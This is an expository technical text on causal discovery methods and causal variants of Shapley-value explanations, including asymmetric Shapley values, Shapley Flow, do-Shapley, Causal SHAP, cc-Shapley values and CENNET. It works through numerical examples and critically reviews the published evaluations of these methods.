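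Researchers usually test discovery methods on simulated data, where they know the graph. In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used 13 real tables with published graphs, from subjects such as weather, proteins and computer networks. Their own method, also called TabCausal, is a neural network trained on many simulated tables and their graphs. The control puts the columns in random order and predicts each one from those before it. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of a method's arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows that it finds, so a perfect graph scores 1.

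| Method | Simulated tables | Simulated tables with named, realistic variables | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| PC | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| LiNGAM | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| TabCausal | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

All three discovery methods did much worse on real tables, and two scored below the control. Later in the year, many of the same researchers tested 18 methods on these tables in *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Using data without interventions, the best method was CDFM, another pretrained network, which scored 0.39. FoundCause, which scored highest on their simulated data at 0.62, scored only 0.21 on the real tables. PC scored 0.18 and the control 0.20.

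F1 makes PC look worse than it is in one respect. The researchers also counted missing, superfluous and reversed arrows, and PC made about 29 such errors per table, compared with the control's 60. PC draws few arrows, so it draws fewer wrong ones. Still, on average only 23% of the arrows it drew were in the published graph.

The published graphs may also be wrong. They come from experts or experiments, and nobody has independently verified them, so a low score could reflect a bad reference graph as well as a bad method. This makes it hard to say how much worse discovery is on real data, but it gives an analyst no reason to trust an arrow just because an algorithm drew it.

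More rows may not help much. On simulated tables with 30 columns, most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 rows, and scores levelled off after 2,000. More columns made the task harder for most methods. PC's score fell from 0.42 with 10 columns to 0.20 with 100. Interventions were more useful to some methods. On the seven real tables with experimental rows, TabCausal scored 0.46.

With results like these, independence tests seem more useful for checking a graph than for drawing one. Every missing arrow in a hand-drawn graph implies that some columns are independent, perhaps after holding others constant. The delivery company's graph implies that the driver's allowance is independent of delivery time once distance and traffic are held constant. If the data clearly show otherwise, an arrow or a common cause is missing, or one of the columns is inaccurate. If the data fit, the graph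 has passed a test that any equivalent graph would also pass.

### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what causes what, so they might supply the knowledge that a table lacks. Early results looked excellent, partly because the models had memorised the answers. Srivastava and colleagues gave a language model only the name and variables of each of three small textbook graphs (Asia, Cancer and Earthquake), and it listed all their arrows correctly. It did much worse on larger textbook graphs and scored zero on four recent graphs from scientific papers.

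Memorisation varies by graph and model. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano could reproduce the Asia network almost perfectly from memory, but little or nothing of the other networks. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model's reading of the column descriptions with statistical tests, found no sign that its results depended on memorised graphs. A good score on a well-known graph is still weak evidence that a model can help with a company's own table.

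Srivastava and colleagues then used their four recent graphs to compare PC, a language model, and a combination of the two. In the combination, PC cannot delete any line that the language model proposed, and the model's directions take precedence over PC's. Where the original data were unavailable, they simulated data from the experts' graph. The table gives F1 scores for the version of PC that uses a test designed for linear relations.

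| Method | COVID-19, lungs | Alzheimer's | Swedish buses | COVID-19, complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| FCI | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Language model | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC with language model | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The combination did best on all four graphs, but hardly better than nothing on the last, which has 63 variables and 138 arrows. It also keeps the language model's mistakes. On the COVID-19 lung graph, 90% of the language model's arrows were correct, compared with 64% of the combination's. The combination still did better overall because it found many more of the true arrows. The language models in this study date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones probably encode more knowledge, but their training data may also include these graphs.

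Language models, like people, do better when asked for a causal order of the variables instead of a graph. Vashishtha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo about each pair of variables in a COVID-19 graph, and the answers formed more than 1,000 loops. When they asked about three variables at a time and took a majority vote, with GPT-4 breaking ties, there were no loops, and the resulting order contradicted none of the true arrows. On a less familiar graph about nerve pain, the order contradicted three arrows and left out 13 of the 22 variables.

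They also used the order to direct the lines PC had left undirected. With 10,000 rows, this reduced the average number of contradicted arrows in Asia from 1.5 to zero. In the nerve-pain graph, the number stayed at 10. The gain was largest where memorisation is most likely, so the Asia result may overstate what an analyst can expect.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that language models should have no role in deciding whether an arrow exists or where it points. They report that the models' answers depend on irrelevant features of the text, such as word order and the distance between two terms. They also show that researchers can inflate results by putting parts of the correct answer into the prompt. They would use a language model to suggest which graphs to try, and statistical tests or scores to choose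 among them.

This is a sensible precaution for arrows that the data can test. But for A – Z – Y, the test results fit three graphs equally well, so the analyst has to use information from outside the table to choose the arrows' directions, or leave them open. An analyst can record a language model's suggestion alongside the experts' opinions, then look for a date, a known mechanism or an experiment that supports it. Repeating the question and counting votes can't replace that evidence, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

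## Putting a causal graph into Shapley values

An analyst who has drawn all or part of a causal graph can build it into the attributions. A Shapley value depends on its value function v(S) and on the orders in which features are added to S, and the graph can change either one. The analyst also has to decide whether v(S) should describe the model's output or the outcome itself, and methods with very similar names differ on this.

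### Setting features instead of observing them

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues keep the average over all orders and change the value function to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

A causal value function is computed by setting the features in S to their actual values, propagating the effects to the other features along the arrows of the causal graph, and averaging the model's output f. A conditional value function also updates the distribution of the other features, but it does so whether they are causes or effects of the features in S. A marginal value function leaves that distribution unchanged.

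In the earlier example, columns A and B agree in 90% of rows, and the model outputs A and ignores B. For a row in which both are 1, the Shapley values divide 0.50 between A and B. The output is 1 whenever A is 1, so the graph affects only v(B), the expected output when someone sets B alone to 1.

If B causes A, setting B to 1 makes A equal 1 in 90% of cases, so v(B) is 0.90. B then adds 0.40 when set first and nothing when set second, which averages to 0.20. A adds 0.50 when set first and 0.10 when set second, which averages to 0.30. If instead A causes B, setting B does not change A, so v(B) stays at 0.50, A gets the full 0.50 and B gets zero. The result is the same if a hidden variable causes both columns. The data are identical in all three cases, so the difference in credit comes only from the graph.

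Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into two parts. When feature *i* joins the features in S, the parts are

- direct: E[ f(xᵢ, x_S, X_rest) | do(x_S) ] − E[ f(Xᵢ, x_S, X_rest) | do(x_S) ]
- indirect: E[ f(xᵢ, x_S, X_rest) | do(x_S, xᵢ) ] − E[ f(xᵢ, x_S, X_rest) | do(x_S) ]

The direct part is the change from entering the feature's value into the model while the other features keep their earlier distribution. The indirect part is the further change when those features respond. If B causes A and the model does not use B, entering B = 1 has no direct effect, so B's 0.20 is entirely indirect and A's 0.30 is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values include only direct effects, so they are zero for a root cause that affects the prediction only through other features.

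The analyst can sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state for each group whether the correlations inside it come from a hidden common cause or from the features influencing one another, without drawing every arrow. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea may share a genetic cause, or each may make the other worse. Setting obesity to a given value changes apnoea only in the second case. An ordinary table of data can't show which case is true, but the analyst's choice between them can determine whether a feature gets any indirect credit. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) uses this causal information to compute the Shapley values in R and Python.

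Heskes and colleagues tried the method on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, with the date columns placed before the weather columns. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted roughly 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The marginal values gave almost identical explanations for the two days, based on the temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and the causal values reflected this by also crediting the season. Heskes and colleagues argue that people would find this explanation more natural, but did not test that claim on readers.

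The values still describe the model, so if a salary model uses the penthouse column, the penthouse would get direct credit, whatever the graph shows about rent and pay.

Even with a correct graph, causal Shapley values can also attribute a decision partly to a feature that was never checked. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all others without checking. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without looking at it. Suppose half of all applicants are men and half have good credit, independently, so that the bank approves 25%. Learning either fact about Alice first lowers the expected approval rate to zero, and learning the other then changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives her gender and her credit −12.5 percentage points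 each. The graph has no arrow between the two features, so causal Shapley values are the same.

The symmetry arises because the formula "approve men with good credit" doesn't show which step came first. Urbaniak and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check and ask what would have happened if she had been a man. This comparison identifies gender as the cause, but it requires a full probabilistic model of the bank's process.

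### Revealing causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had earlier put the causal knowledge into the orders. They keep the conditional value function and define

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(features up to and including *i* in order π) − v(features before *i*) ]

where the sum runs over all orders π and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. In the version for root causes, an order gets weight only if every known cause comes before its effects.

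If B causes A, the only allowed order is B and then A. B gets 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and A gets the remaining 0.10. If a hidden variable causes both, either column can come first, so the result is the ordinary conditional Shapley values, which average over both orders. B then gets 0.20, although setting B would change neither A nor the output.

| Graph | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
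|---|---|---|
| B → A | A 0.30, B 0.20 | A 0.10, B 0.40 |
| A → B | A 0.50, B 0 | A 0.50, B 0 |
| A ← hidden variable → B | A 0.50, B 0 | A 0.30, B 0.20 |

The method works with very little causal knowledge. For a neural network that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000, Frye and colleagues specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other columns, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the later columns. We can read this larger value as the influence of sex through those columns only if nothing else links sex to them. That is plausible for sex, but less so for native country, because parents' education may affect both where a child is born and how long the child stays in school.

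Reversing the order can be used to test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which more men got in only because more women applied to the competitive department. They revealed the department before gender, so the value for gender measured what it added once the department was known, which was zero. In a second simulation, men also received more referrals, which were not recorded in the data, and the value for gender was no longer zero.

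The test can give a false alarm, however. If an unrecorded trait such as ambition affects both the choice of department and admission, the department is a collider:

gender → department ← ambition → admission

Knowing the department then links gender to ambition, and gender gets credit even if nobody discriminates.

Asymmetric values also react to arrows that carry no influence. The stairwell lamp described earlier is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up. When the lamp is on, a model that predicts it perfectly gives each switch 0.25. If the analyst then declares that the first switch precedes the second, although their positions remain independent, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.50. This is because knowing only the first switch's position doesn't change the expected prediction, while adding the second determines it. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues compared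 with asymmetric values on the same function, stay at 0.25 each.

### Giving the credit to arrows

Both methods divide one total among the features, so adding either a mediator or its cause to the table takes credit away from the other. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by assigning credit to the arrows of the graph, including those from the features into the model.

The calculation compares the case with a background case. At the start, every variable has its background value. One then follows the arrows from the root causes, passing each changed value on to the next variable until it reaches the model. If the model's output changes, every arrow along the path gets that change as credit. Because the result can depend on which path one follows first, one averages over the possible depth-first orders, which follow each route to its end before starting another. The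 credit of an arrow *e* is then

φ(e) = Σ average change in output when path *p* is added

where the sum runs over all paths *p* that contain *e*.

Suppose B causes A, in the sense that A copies B except when an independent random event flips it, which happens in 10% of rows. Using all the rows as background cases gives

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| B → A | 0.45 |
| random event → A | 0.05 |
| A → model | 0.50 |
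| B → model | 0 |

The credit flowing into A equals the credit flowing out. A reader can see that the model uses only A and that most of A's contribution originates in B. But 0.45 and 0.50 are largely the same credit measured at two points in the graph, so adding them would count that credit twice. The split between B and the random event also depends on the assumed equation, which the graph alone does not supply.

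In a test with linear models, Wang and colleagues calculated the true direct and indirect effects of each feature. Shapley Flow reproduced both without error, marginal values reproduced only the direct effects, and asymmetric values got both wrong. Shapley Flow was given the same graph that defined the true effects, so the test checks that the method works as defined but doesn't show how well it works when the graph is wrong.

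Their example from a national health survey is more informative about the alternatives. They used a model that predicted survival to compare a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. The conditional Shapley value for age was −0.26, as if being five years older lowered the risk. The 40-year-old's magnesium level was typical of somebody older, so when the calculation added magnesium before age, adding the true age lowered the expected risk. The asymmetric value, which never infers age from magnesium, was 0.16, meaning that the extra years raised the predicted risk, as expected.

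Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues admit that their graph for the survey was oversimplified. They argue that other methods make causal assumptions too, but don't state them. Marginal values, for example, correspond to a graph in which no feature influences another.

### Replacing the model by the outcome

Tom wants to know about his salary, not about a program's output. Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed the do-Shapley value in 2022, and its value function, as Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give it, is

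v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Do-Shapley values differ from causal Shapley values only in using the outcome, Y, in place of the model's output, f(X). The two can give completely different results, although Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) treat them as the same in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*. A feature that does not influence the outcome, directly or indirectly, always has a do-Shapley value of zero. The penthouse feature therefore gets zero, even if the model relies on it more than on any other feature.

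The analyst has to know the full graph, including where hidden common causes lie, and each effect has to be *identifiable*, meaning that the graph and the data together determine it. Parafita and colleagues use an example in which age affects education and salary, and education also affects seniority. To find the expected salary after setting education to *e*, one averages over the ages in the population:

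E[ salary | do(education = e) ] = Σ E[ salary | education = e, age = a ] × P(age = a)

The formula omits seniority because seniority is a mediator. With ten features, there are 1,024 sets S, and each may need its own formula and fitted models.

Parafita and colleagues therefore fit a single structural causal model that follows the given graph, and use it to simulate every intervention. If an effect is identifiable, any such model that exactly reproduces the data distribution will give the right answer, even if its equations differ from the real ones. A model fitted to a finite table will only approximate that answer.

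Witter and colleagues reduce the work further by skipping redundant interventions. In a chain of ten features leading to the outcome, setting the last one blocks the effects of all the others, so every set that contains it has the same value. The calculation then needs only ten interventions besides the base value. If each feature has its own arrow into the outcome, all 1,024 sets can differ. They also prove that if the effect of setting each feature by itself is identifiable, the effects of all combinations are too, so the analyst only has to check the features one at a time.

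A do-Shapley value is a share of credit, so the suggested reading, such as "Prescribing prednisone decreased reported pain by two marks", is too strong. Suppose B causes A and the outcome always equals A. Setting B to 1 raises the expected outcome from 0.50 to 0.90, an effect of 0.40. B's do-Shapley value is only 0.20, because in half of the orders A is set first, and setting B then changes nothing. The effect of 0.40 appears only as an intermediate step in the calculation.

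### When the graph comes from the same table

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to spare the analyst the drawing. Urbaniak and colleagues also use the name "Causal SHAP", but for causal Shapley values. The method of Ng and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the PC algorithm on the features and the outcome.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow by regression. PC often leaves several graphs possible, so a procedure called IDA does this for each of them, and the method averages the results.
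3. Multiply the strengths along every path from a feature to the outcome and add up the paths. This gives the feature's total effect Wᵢ, and its weight is γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|.
4. Calculate a causal Shapley value for each feature, drawing the unknown features from their causes in the graph, and multiply it by the weight.
5. Multiply all the results by a common factor so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.

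Suppose the graph is B → A → outcome, with strengths of 0.8 and 1. The weights are then 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for B and 1/1.8 = 0.56 for A. Multiplying the causal Shapley values of 0.20 and 0.30 by these weights gives 0.09 and 0.17. The last step scales these up to 0.17 for B and 0.33 for A.

The weights come from the outcome and the Shapley values come from the model, which causes trouble when a feature's effects on the two differ. Anna has a degree and rents a penthouse, and the salary model gives her a 75% chance of a high salary, 45 points above the average. The penthouse has no causal path to salary, so its weight is zero, and the last step gives all 45 points to the degree, the only other feature. But if the penthouse were unknown, the same model would predict only 45%, which is 15 points above the average, so the explanation no longer describes the model. It doesn't describe her pay either,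 since the 45 points are still a change in the prediction. Raskutti and colleagues would call the penthouse causally irrelevant but functionally relevant, and a single number cannot express both.

The rescaling can also reverse the signs of the values. Suppose two independent causes move a prediction by +30 and −20 points, a total of +10, and their weights are 0.35 and 0.65. The weighted values are +10.5 and −13, which add up to −2.5. To reach +10, the rescaling multiplies both by −4, so the cause that raised the prediction gets −42 and the one that lowered it gets +52. If the first cause moved the prediction by +35 instead, its final value would fall to −245. Ng and colleagues prove that, before rescaling, a feature's value never falls when its contribution to the model grows. They say that this easily carries over to the rescaled values, but this example shows that it does not.

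Causal SHAP was tested on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee. It gave coffee exactly zero, while a standard version of SHAP gave it 1.95. For smoking, Causal SHAP gave 5.35, against a "ground truth" of 5.22. However, the "ground truth" values are ordinary SHAP values computed with only the direct causes as features. The comparison therefore measures how closely Causal SHAP matches an explanation without coffee, even though the model being explained had coffee as an input.

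Ng and colleagues report a root mean square error of 0.017 for Causal SHAP and 1.64 for the next best method, but their attributions show that these figures are sums of squared errors. The root mean square errors would be about 0.09 and 0.90, so Causal SHAP still has the lowest error. In a second simulation it was also closest to the reference values overall, but it attributed 2.24 to sleep duration, where the reference value was 3.64.

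The evaluation on real medical data used an insertion test, which adds features to the model in order of importance and measures how quickly the predictions improve. The table gives the mean AUROC and its standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.8594 ± 0.0227 | 0.6271 ± 0.0190 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.8548 ± 0.0284 | 0.6263 ± 0.0149 |
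| Conditional Shapley values | 0.8589 ± 0.0244 | 0.6243 ± 0.0132 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.8274 ± 0.0359 | 0.5868 ± 0.0262 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.8225 ± 0.0356 | 0.6177 ± 0.0170 |

Causal SHAP leads the runner-up by 0.0005 and 0.0008, far less than the variation between runs. Even a larger lead would be little evidence that it identifies causes, because the test rewards features that help the model predict, so a column that leaked the outcome would score very well.

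### Observing the feature, setting its context

The example of the patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test calls for something else. Its graph is

breakfast → glucose ← diabetes

Neither feature causes diabetes, so do-Shapley values are zero for both. Yet glucose is plainly informative about diabetes and breakfast by itself is not, and a doctor might want an explanation that reflects this. Martin and Haufe designed the cc-Shapley value, short for "causal context", for such cases. With the usual Shapley weights, it averages

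E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

over all sets S of other features. One observes the feature of interest but sets the others, which serve as its context.

Observing glucose makes breakfast and diabetes dependent, but setting glucose removes the arrows from both into it. An imposed value is not evidence of what the patient ate or whether the patient is ill, so breakfast and diabetes remain independent. The same argument holds for any collider, because setting a variable removes every arrow into it. Breakfast therefore adds nothing, either alone or with glucose as the context, so its cc-Shapley value is zero.

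No arrow in the graph points to breakfast, so setting it is equivalent to observing it, and glucose's Shapley value still takes breakfast into account. For the patient who ate 110 g of carbohydrate and had a reading of 130, the reading alone raises the chance of diabetes from 15% to 18%. Once breakfast is known, the same reading lowers the chance from 15% to nearly zero. Glucose's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, +3 and −15, which is −6 percentage points.

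All the methods that work on single features can explain this patient. The table gives their values in percentage points, assuming that the model outputs the true probability of diabetes:

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley values | −9 | −6 | −15 |
| Causal Shapley values | −19 | +4 | −15 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| do-Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
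| cc-Shapley values | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Martin and Haufe regard the negative causal Shapley value for breakfast as false. It is false as a claim about diabetes, but causal Shapley values explain the model, and the model's output falls when one enters a bigger breakfast and leaves glucose at 130. Martin and Haufe's own values do not add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, so they are not a complete breakdown of the prediction.

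Asymmetric values also give breakfast zero here, but Martin and Haufe found that these values treat causes and symptoms inconsistently. If a feature influences the outcome through a mediator, the feature comes first in the order and gets credit for everything it predicts. If the outcome influences the feature through a mediator, the mediator comes first and the feature gets nothing. The cc-Shapley value always includes what the feature predicts on its own, so the feature gets some credit in both cases.

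Looking at each feature alone would be a simpler way to avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that work only together, such as the switches of the stairwell lamp. Once someone has set one switch, observing the other changes the probability that the lamp is on from 0.5 to 0 or 1. When the lamp is on, each switch therefore has a cc-Shapley value of 0.25, the average of 0 (alone) and 0.5 (with the other switch as context).

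Martin and Haufe checked the method on 3,000 random linear systems, using the LiNGAM algorithm to find the graphs. They compared how strongly one feature predicted the outcome by itself and how strongly it did so with a second feature as context. When the second feature acted almost only as a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's predictive strength a lot, while setting it changed almost nothing. The systems were built to satisfy LiNGAM's assumptions, which real datasets may not satisfy.

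For real data they used the protein measurements described earlier, with each of eight proteins sorted into three levels. They fitted a model of each protein from its causes in the published graph and simulated the interventions. The cc-Shapley values for PKC were slightly positive, in line with what PKC alone predicts about PKA, whereas its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative. High levels of P38 also had negative ordinary Shapley values in many cases, and its cc-Shapley values were closer to what P38 predicts alone. For Jnk, the two kinds of value were similar. One would expect this pattern if colliders had distorted the ordinary values, but nobody knows the correct attributions for these proteins, and agreement with the single-feature result doesn't prove that a value is right.

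A positive cc-Shapley value is no evidence that a feature is a cause. Suppose A causes both B and the outcome, and the outcome always equals A. B still predicts the outcome when observed alone, so its cc-Shapley value is 0.20, whereas its do-Shapley value is zero. The penthouse would likewise get credit for predicting Tom's salary. The method removes associations that come from colliders but deliberately keeps those from symptoms, so it is better suited to diagnosis than to advice on what to change.

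### Matching the method to the question

What the analyst knows about the graph limits the choice, and what the reader asked should decide it.

| Method | What the analyst must know | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Which features come before which, at least in part | Similar to conditional Shapley values | How much does each feature add to the prediction once its known causes are known? |
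| Causal Shapley values | A partial order, and whether hidden causes explain the correlations within each group | Similar to conditional Shapley values, higher than marginal ones | How does setting each feature move the model's output, directly and through other features? |
| Shapley Flow | The complete graph of the features, and an equation for each | Many simulated passes through the graph (10,000 orders per explanation in the original tests) | Along which arrows does a difference in the model's output arise? |
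| do-Shapley values | The complete graph including the outcome, with identifiable effects | Between *d* and 2^*d* interventions for *d* features, on a fitted causal model | How can one divide the outcome's response to interventions among the features? |
| Causal SHAP | No graph in advance, but PC's assumptions must hold | About six minutes for a dataset with 31 features, nearly all of it for the Shapley values | None cleanly, because it mixes effects on the outcome with contributions to the model |
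| cc-Shapley values | The complete graph including the outcome | Two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features | What does each feature reveal about the outcome, without collider bias? |

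## Explaining a neural network by direct causes alone

Causal Shapley values and related methods assign a number to every feature, whereas Isozaki and colleagues would name only the direct causes. They also object that LIME and SHAP add up separate contributions, which can hide factors that explain a prediction only in combination. For example, a patient's sex alone rarely explains a disease, but sex together with an underlying condition and a high blood reading may.

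CENNET (Causal Explanations for Neural NETwork predictors) uses the PC algorithm, as Causal SHAP does, but it searches for the causes of the network's internal values instead of the causes of the outcome.

### Searching the last hidden layer

A neural network calculates its output in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between the inputs and the output are *hidden layers*, and the output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last one, plus a constant:

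output = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + b

For a yes/no outcome, a final function turns this sum into a probability.

A very small network can predict the stairwell lamp, which is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up. Write s₁ and s₂ for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down:

- n₁ = max(0, s₁ − s₂)
- n₂ = max(0, s₂ − s₁)
- output = n₁ + n₂

The first neuron is 1 only when the first switch is up and the second is down, and the second neuron is 1 only in the opposite case.

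CENNET treats each neuron in the last hidden layer as an extra column of the table and looks for its direct causes among the inputs. Isozaki and colleagues call these *characteristic correlated variables*. An input X is a characteristic correlated variable of a neuron n if

- X comes before n in the causal order, and
- no set of other variables brings the partial correlation between X and n to zero.

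A partial correlation is the correlation that remains after holding other variables fixed. The first condition always holds because the network computes its neurons' values from its inputs.

Both switches qualify as causes of n₁. Suppose the table also records whether a cleaner came that day, and the cleaner tends to leave the first switch up. The cleaner's visits are correlated with n₁, but among days when the first switch is in the same position, they provide no further information about n₁, so CENNET drops that column.

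Isozaki and colleagues support this choice with a theorem about entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a value is certain. Once a variable's characteristic correlated variables are known, no other columns except its effects can further reduce the uncertainty about it. The neuron n₁ has an entropy of 0.81 bits if each switch is up half the time. Knowing the first switch reduces this to 0.5 bits, and knowing both reduces it to zero, so knowing about the cleaner cannot reduce it further.

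The theorem guarantees that the selected columns contain all the available information for predicting the neuron, but it does not connect the neuron to the outcome. The proof also assumes that the selected columns are the neuron's true direct causes, so it does not cover mistakes by the PC algorithm.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network and record the value of each last-layer neuron for every training row.
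2. Divide the numerical inputs and the neurons into categories. In the experiments, each numerical column became three categories of equal size.
3. For each neuron, run the PC algorithm and keep the inputs that remain connected to the neuron.
4. List these inputs for all the neurons. This is the *global* explanation, which describes the network as a whole.
5. To explain a single prediction, score the case's value on each kept input and every combination of these values up to a chosen size, then sort by score. This is the *local* explanation.

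### Scoring single features and combinations

The score depends on how much more common a neuron's current value is among similar cases than in general. Let z be the category of the neuron's value in this case, and let x be one or more of the case's input values. The *explanation power* of x for the neuron is

log [ P(z | x) / P(z) ]

For each neuron with positive explanation power, CENNET multiplies that power by the neuron's contribution to the output, wᵢnᵢ, and then adds up the results. Neurons with negative weights therefore lower the total. The published formula also adds the constant b, which does not affect the order of the candidates because it is the same for all of them.

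On a day when the first switch is up, the second is down and the lamp is on, the second neuron is 0 and contributes nothing. The first neuron is 1 and has a weight of 1. It equals 1 on a quarter of all days, so P(z) = 0.25.

| Candidate reason | P(z given x) | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| First switch up | 0.50 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| Second switch down | 0.50 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| First switch up and second switch down | 1.00 | log 4 = 1.39 |

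The combination wins, as it should, because neither position alone turns on the lamp.

The score has two weaknesses that this example doesn't show. First, P(z | x) is estimated from observations, not interventions, so a feature that passes the causal selection can still get credit for the effects of features correlated with it. Suppose two binary features, A and B, agree in 90% of rows, and each is 1 half the time. A neuron follows B almost exactly but also depends slightly on A. When both features are 1, B's explanation power is about log(1/0.5) = 0.69. A's is nearly as high, at about log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, although changing A would hardly affect the neuron.

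Second, rare combinations can score highly by chance. If only three training rows share a combination and the neuron happened to be high in all three, the estimated P(z | x) is 1. Isozaki and colleagues allow a limit on combination size, which reduces but does not eliminate this problem.

### Why the search targets neurons

In preliminary experiments, Isozaki and colleagues tried the simpler approach of running the PC algorithm on the outcome itself. The algorithm kept too few features to explain individual predictions, and it even missed features that they had built into the simulated outcome as direct causes.

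One of these was X₁ in a dataset that Isozaki and colleagues call Category, where three yes/no features determine the probability of the outcome. With the other two features fixed, changing X₁ can move this probability by as much as 60 percentage points, up in some rows and down in others. These changes almost cancel out. If all combinations are equally common, the average probability is 48.75% when X₁ is 0 and 51.25% when it is 1. With their 8,000 training rows and 1% significance level, a test would miss this 2.5-point gap more often than not. The PC algorithm would then delete the line between X₁ and the outcome before checking any combinations of features.

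In the extreme case of the lamp, PC finds no causes of the lamp itself, but it finds both switches when it searches for causes of n₁, because the network has split the pattern into simpler parts. This result depends on how training turned out. A network with more layers could compute "exactly one switch is up" in a single last-layer neuron, and CENNET would then find neither switch.

Such causes can be found without changing the target. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) drops the usual assumption that every direct cause is detectable alone, and requires only that each be detectable when up to two variables are considered together. The paper's modified search can therefore find both switches by testing them as a pair. It cannot identify from the data which of the three variables is the effect, but anyone who knows that the switches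 control the lamp can.

### How well CENNET ranked known causes

Isozaki and colleagues compared CENNET with four methods: LIME, a more stable version called S-LIME, SHAP, and Active Coalition of Variables (ACV). They trained networks with two hidden layers, the second with five neurons, and used each method to rank the possible reasons for each test prediction. A method did well if it ranked the direct causes near the top.

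The first three datasets were simulated, with 10,000 rows and ten features each:

- **Additive.** Four features contributed separately to the outcome. CENNET did about as well as LIME, S-LIME and SHAP, and ACV did worst.
- **Switching.** The value of one feature determined which of six others mattered. The correct answer for each row was one of 45 possible pairs. CENNET had the best average rank and most often placed the correct pair in the top five. It did not differ detectably from SHAP in how often the correct pair came first (p = 0.324).
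- **Category.** The correct answer was the combination of three features. CENNET did best, both for first place and for the top five.

The last two comparisons favour CENNET because the researchers scored combinations for the other methods by adding up the importance of each feature, which is a crude use of methods designed to score single features. The numerical features in the first two datasets were also drawn separately, so CENNET had no pseudo-correlated columns to remove.

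The next experiment did include such columns. Isozaki and colleagues sampled data from four causal networks that experts had built: Alarm (patient monitoring), Hailfinder (severe weather), Insurance (car insurance) and Carpo. They chose ten yes/no outcomes and gave each neural network a mixture of direct causes, indirect causes, pseudo-correlated columns and effects of the outcome. The table shows the average rank of the direct causes as a set, where lower is better. S-LIME's results were almost identical to LIME's.

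| Outcome | Direct causes | LIME | SHAP | ACV | CENNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, SHUNT | 2 | 6.96 | 37.50 | 22.41 | 28.31 |
| Alarm, HISTORY | 1 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| Alarm, CATECHOL | 3 | 103.18 | 96.74 | 118.11 | 24.75 |
| Hailfinder, WindFieldMt | 1 | 7.69 | 7.54 | 7.11 | 2.13 |
| Hailfinder, ScenRelAMCIN | 1 | 9.06 | 7.72 | 7.96 | 1.43 |
| Insurance, Othercar | 1 | 4.32 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 2.28 |
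| Insurance, Vehicleyear | 2 | 79.21 | 70.72 | 43.74 | 29.14 |
| Insurance, Antilock | 2 | 41.22 | 15.89 | 31.86 | 8.63 |
| Insurance, Airbag | 2 | 12.69 | 4.74 | 13.35 | 3.54 |
| Carpo, N42 | 3 | 111.42 | 95.36 | 81.69 | 86.23 |

CENNET was best for seven of the ten outcomes, often by a wide margin. For CATECHOL, the level of stress hormones, there were 14 candidate columns, so there were 364 possible sets of three. If the ranking covered all of these, a random order would put the correct set at about 182 on average, so CENNET's 25 is much better than chance. CENNET was also the fastest method for nine outcomes, taking at most 36 seconds to explain 500 cases once the probabilities had been calculated.

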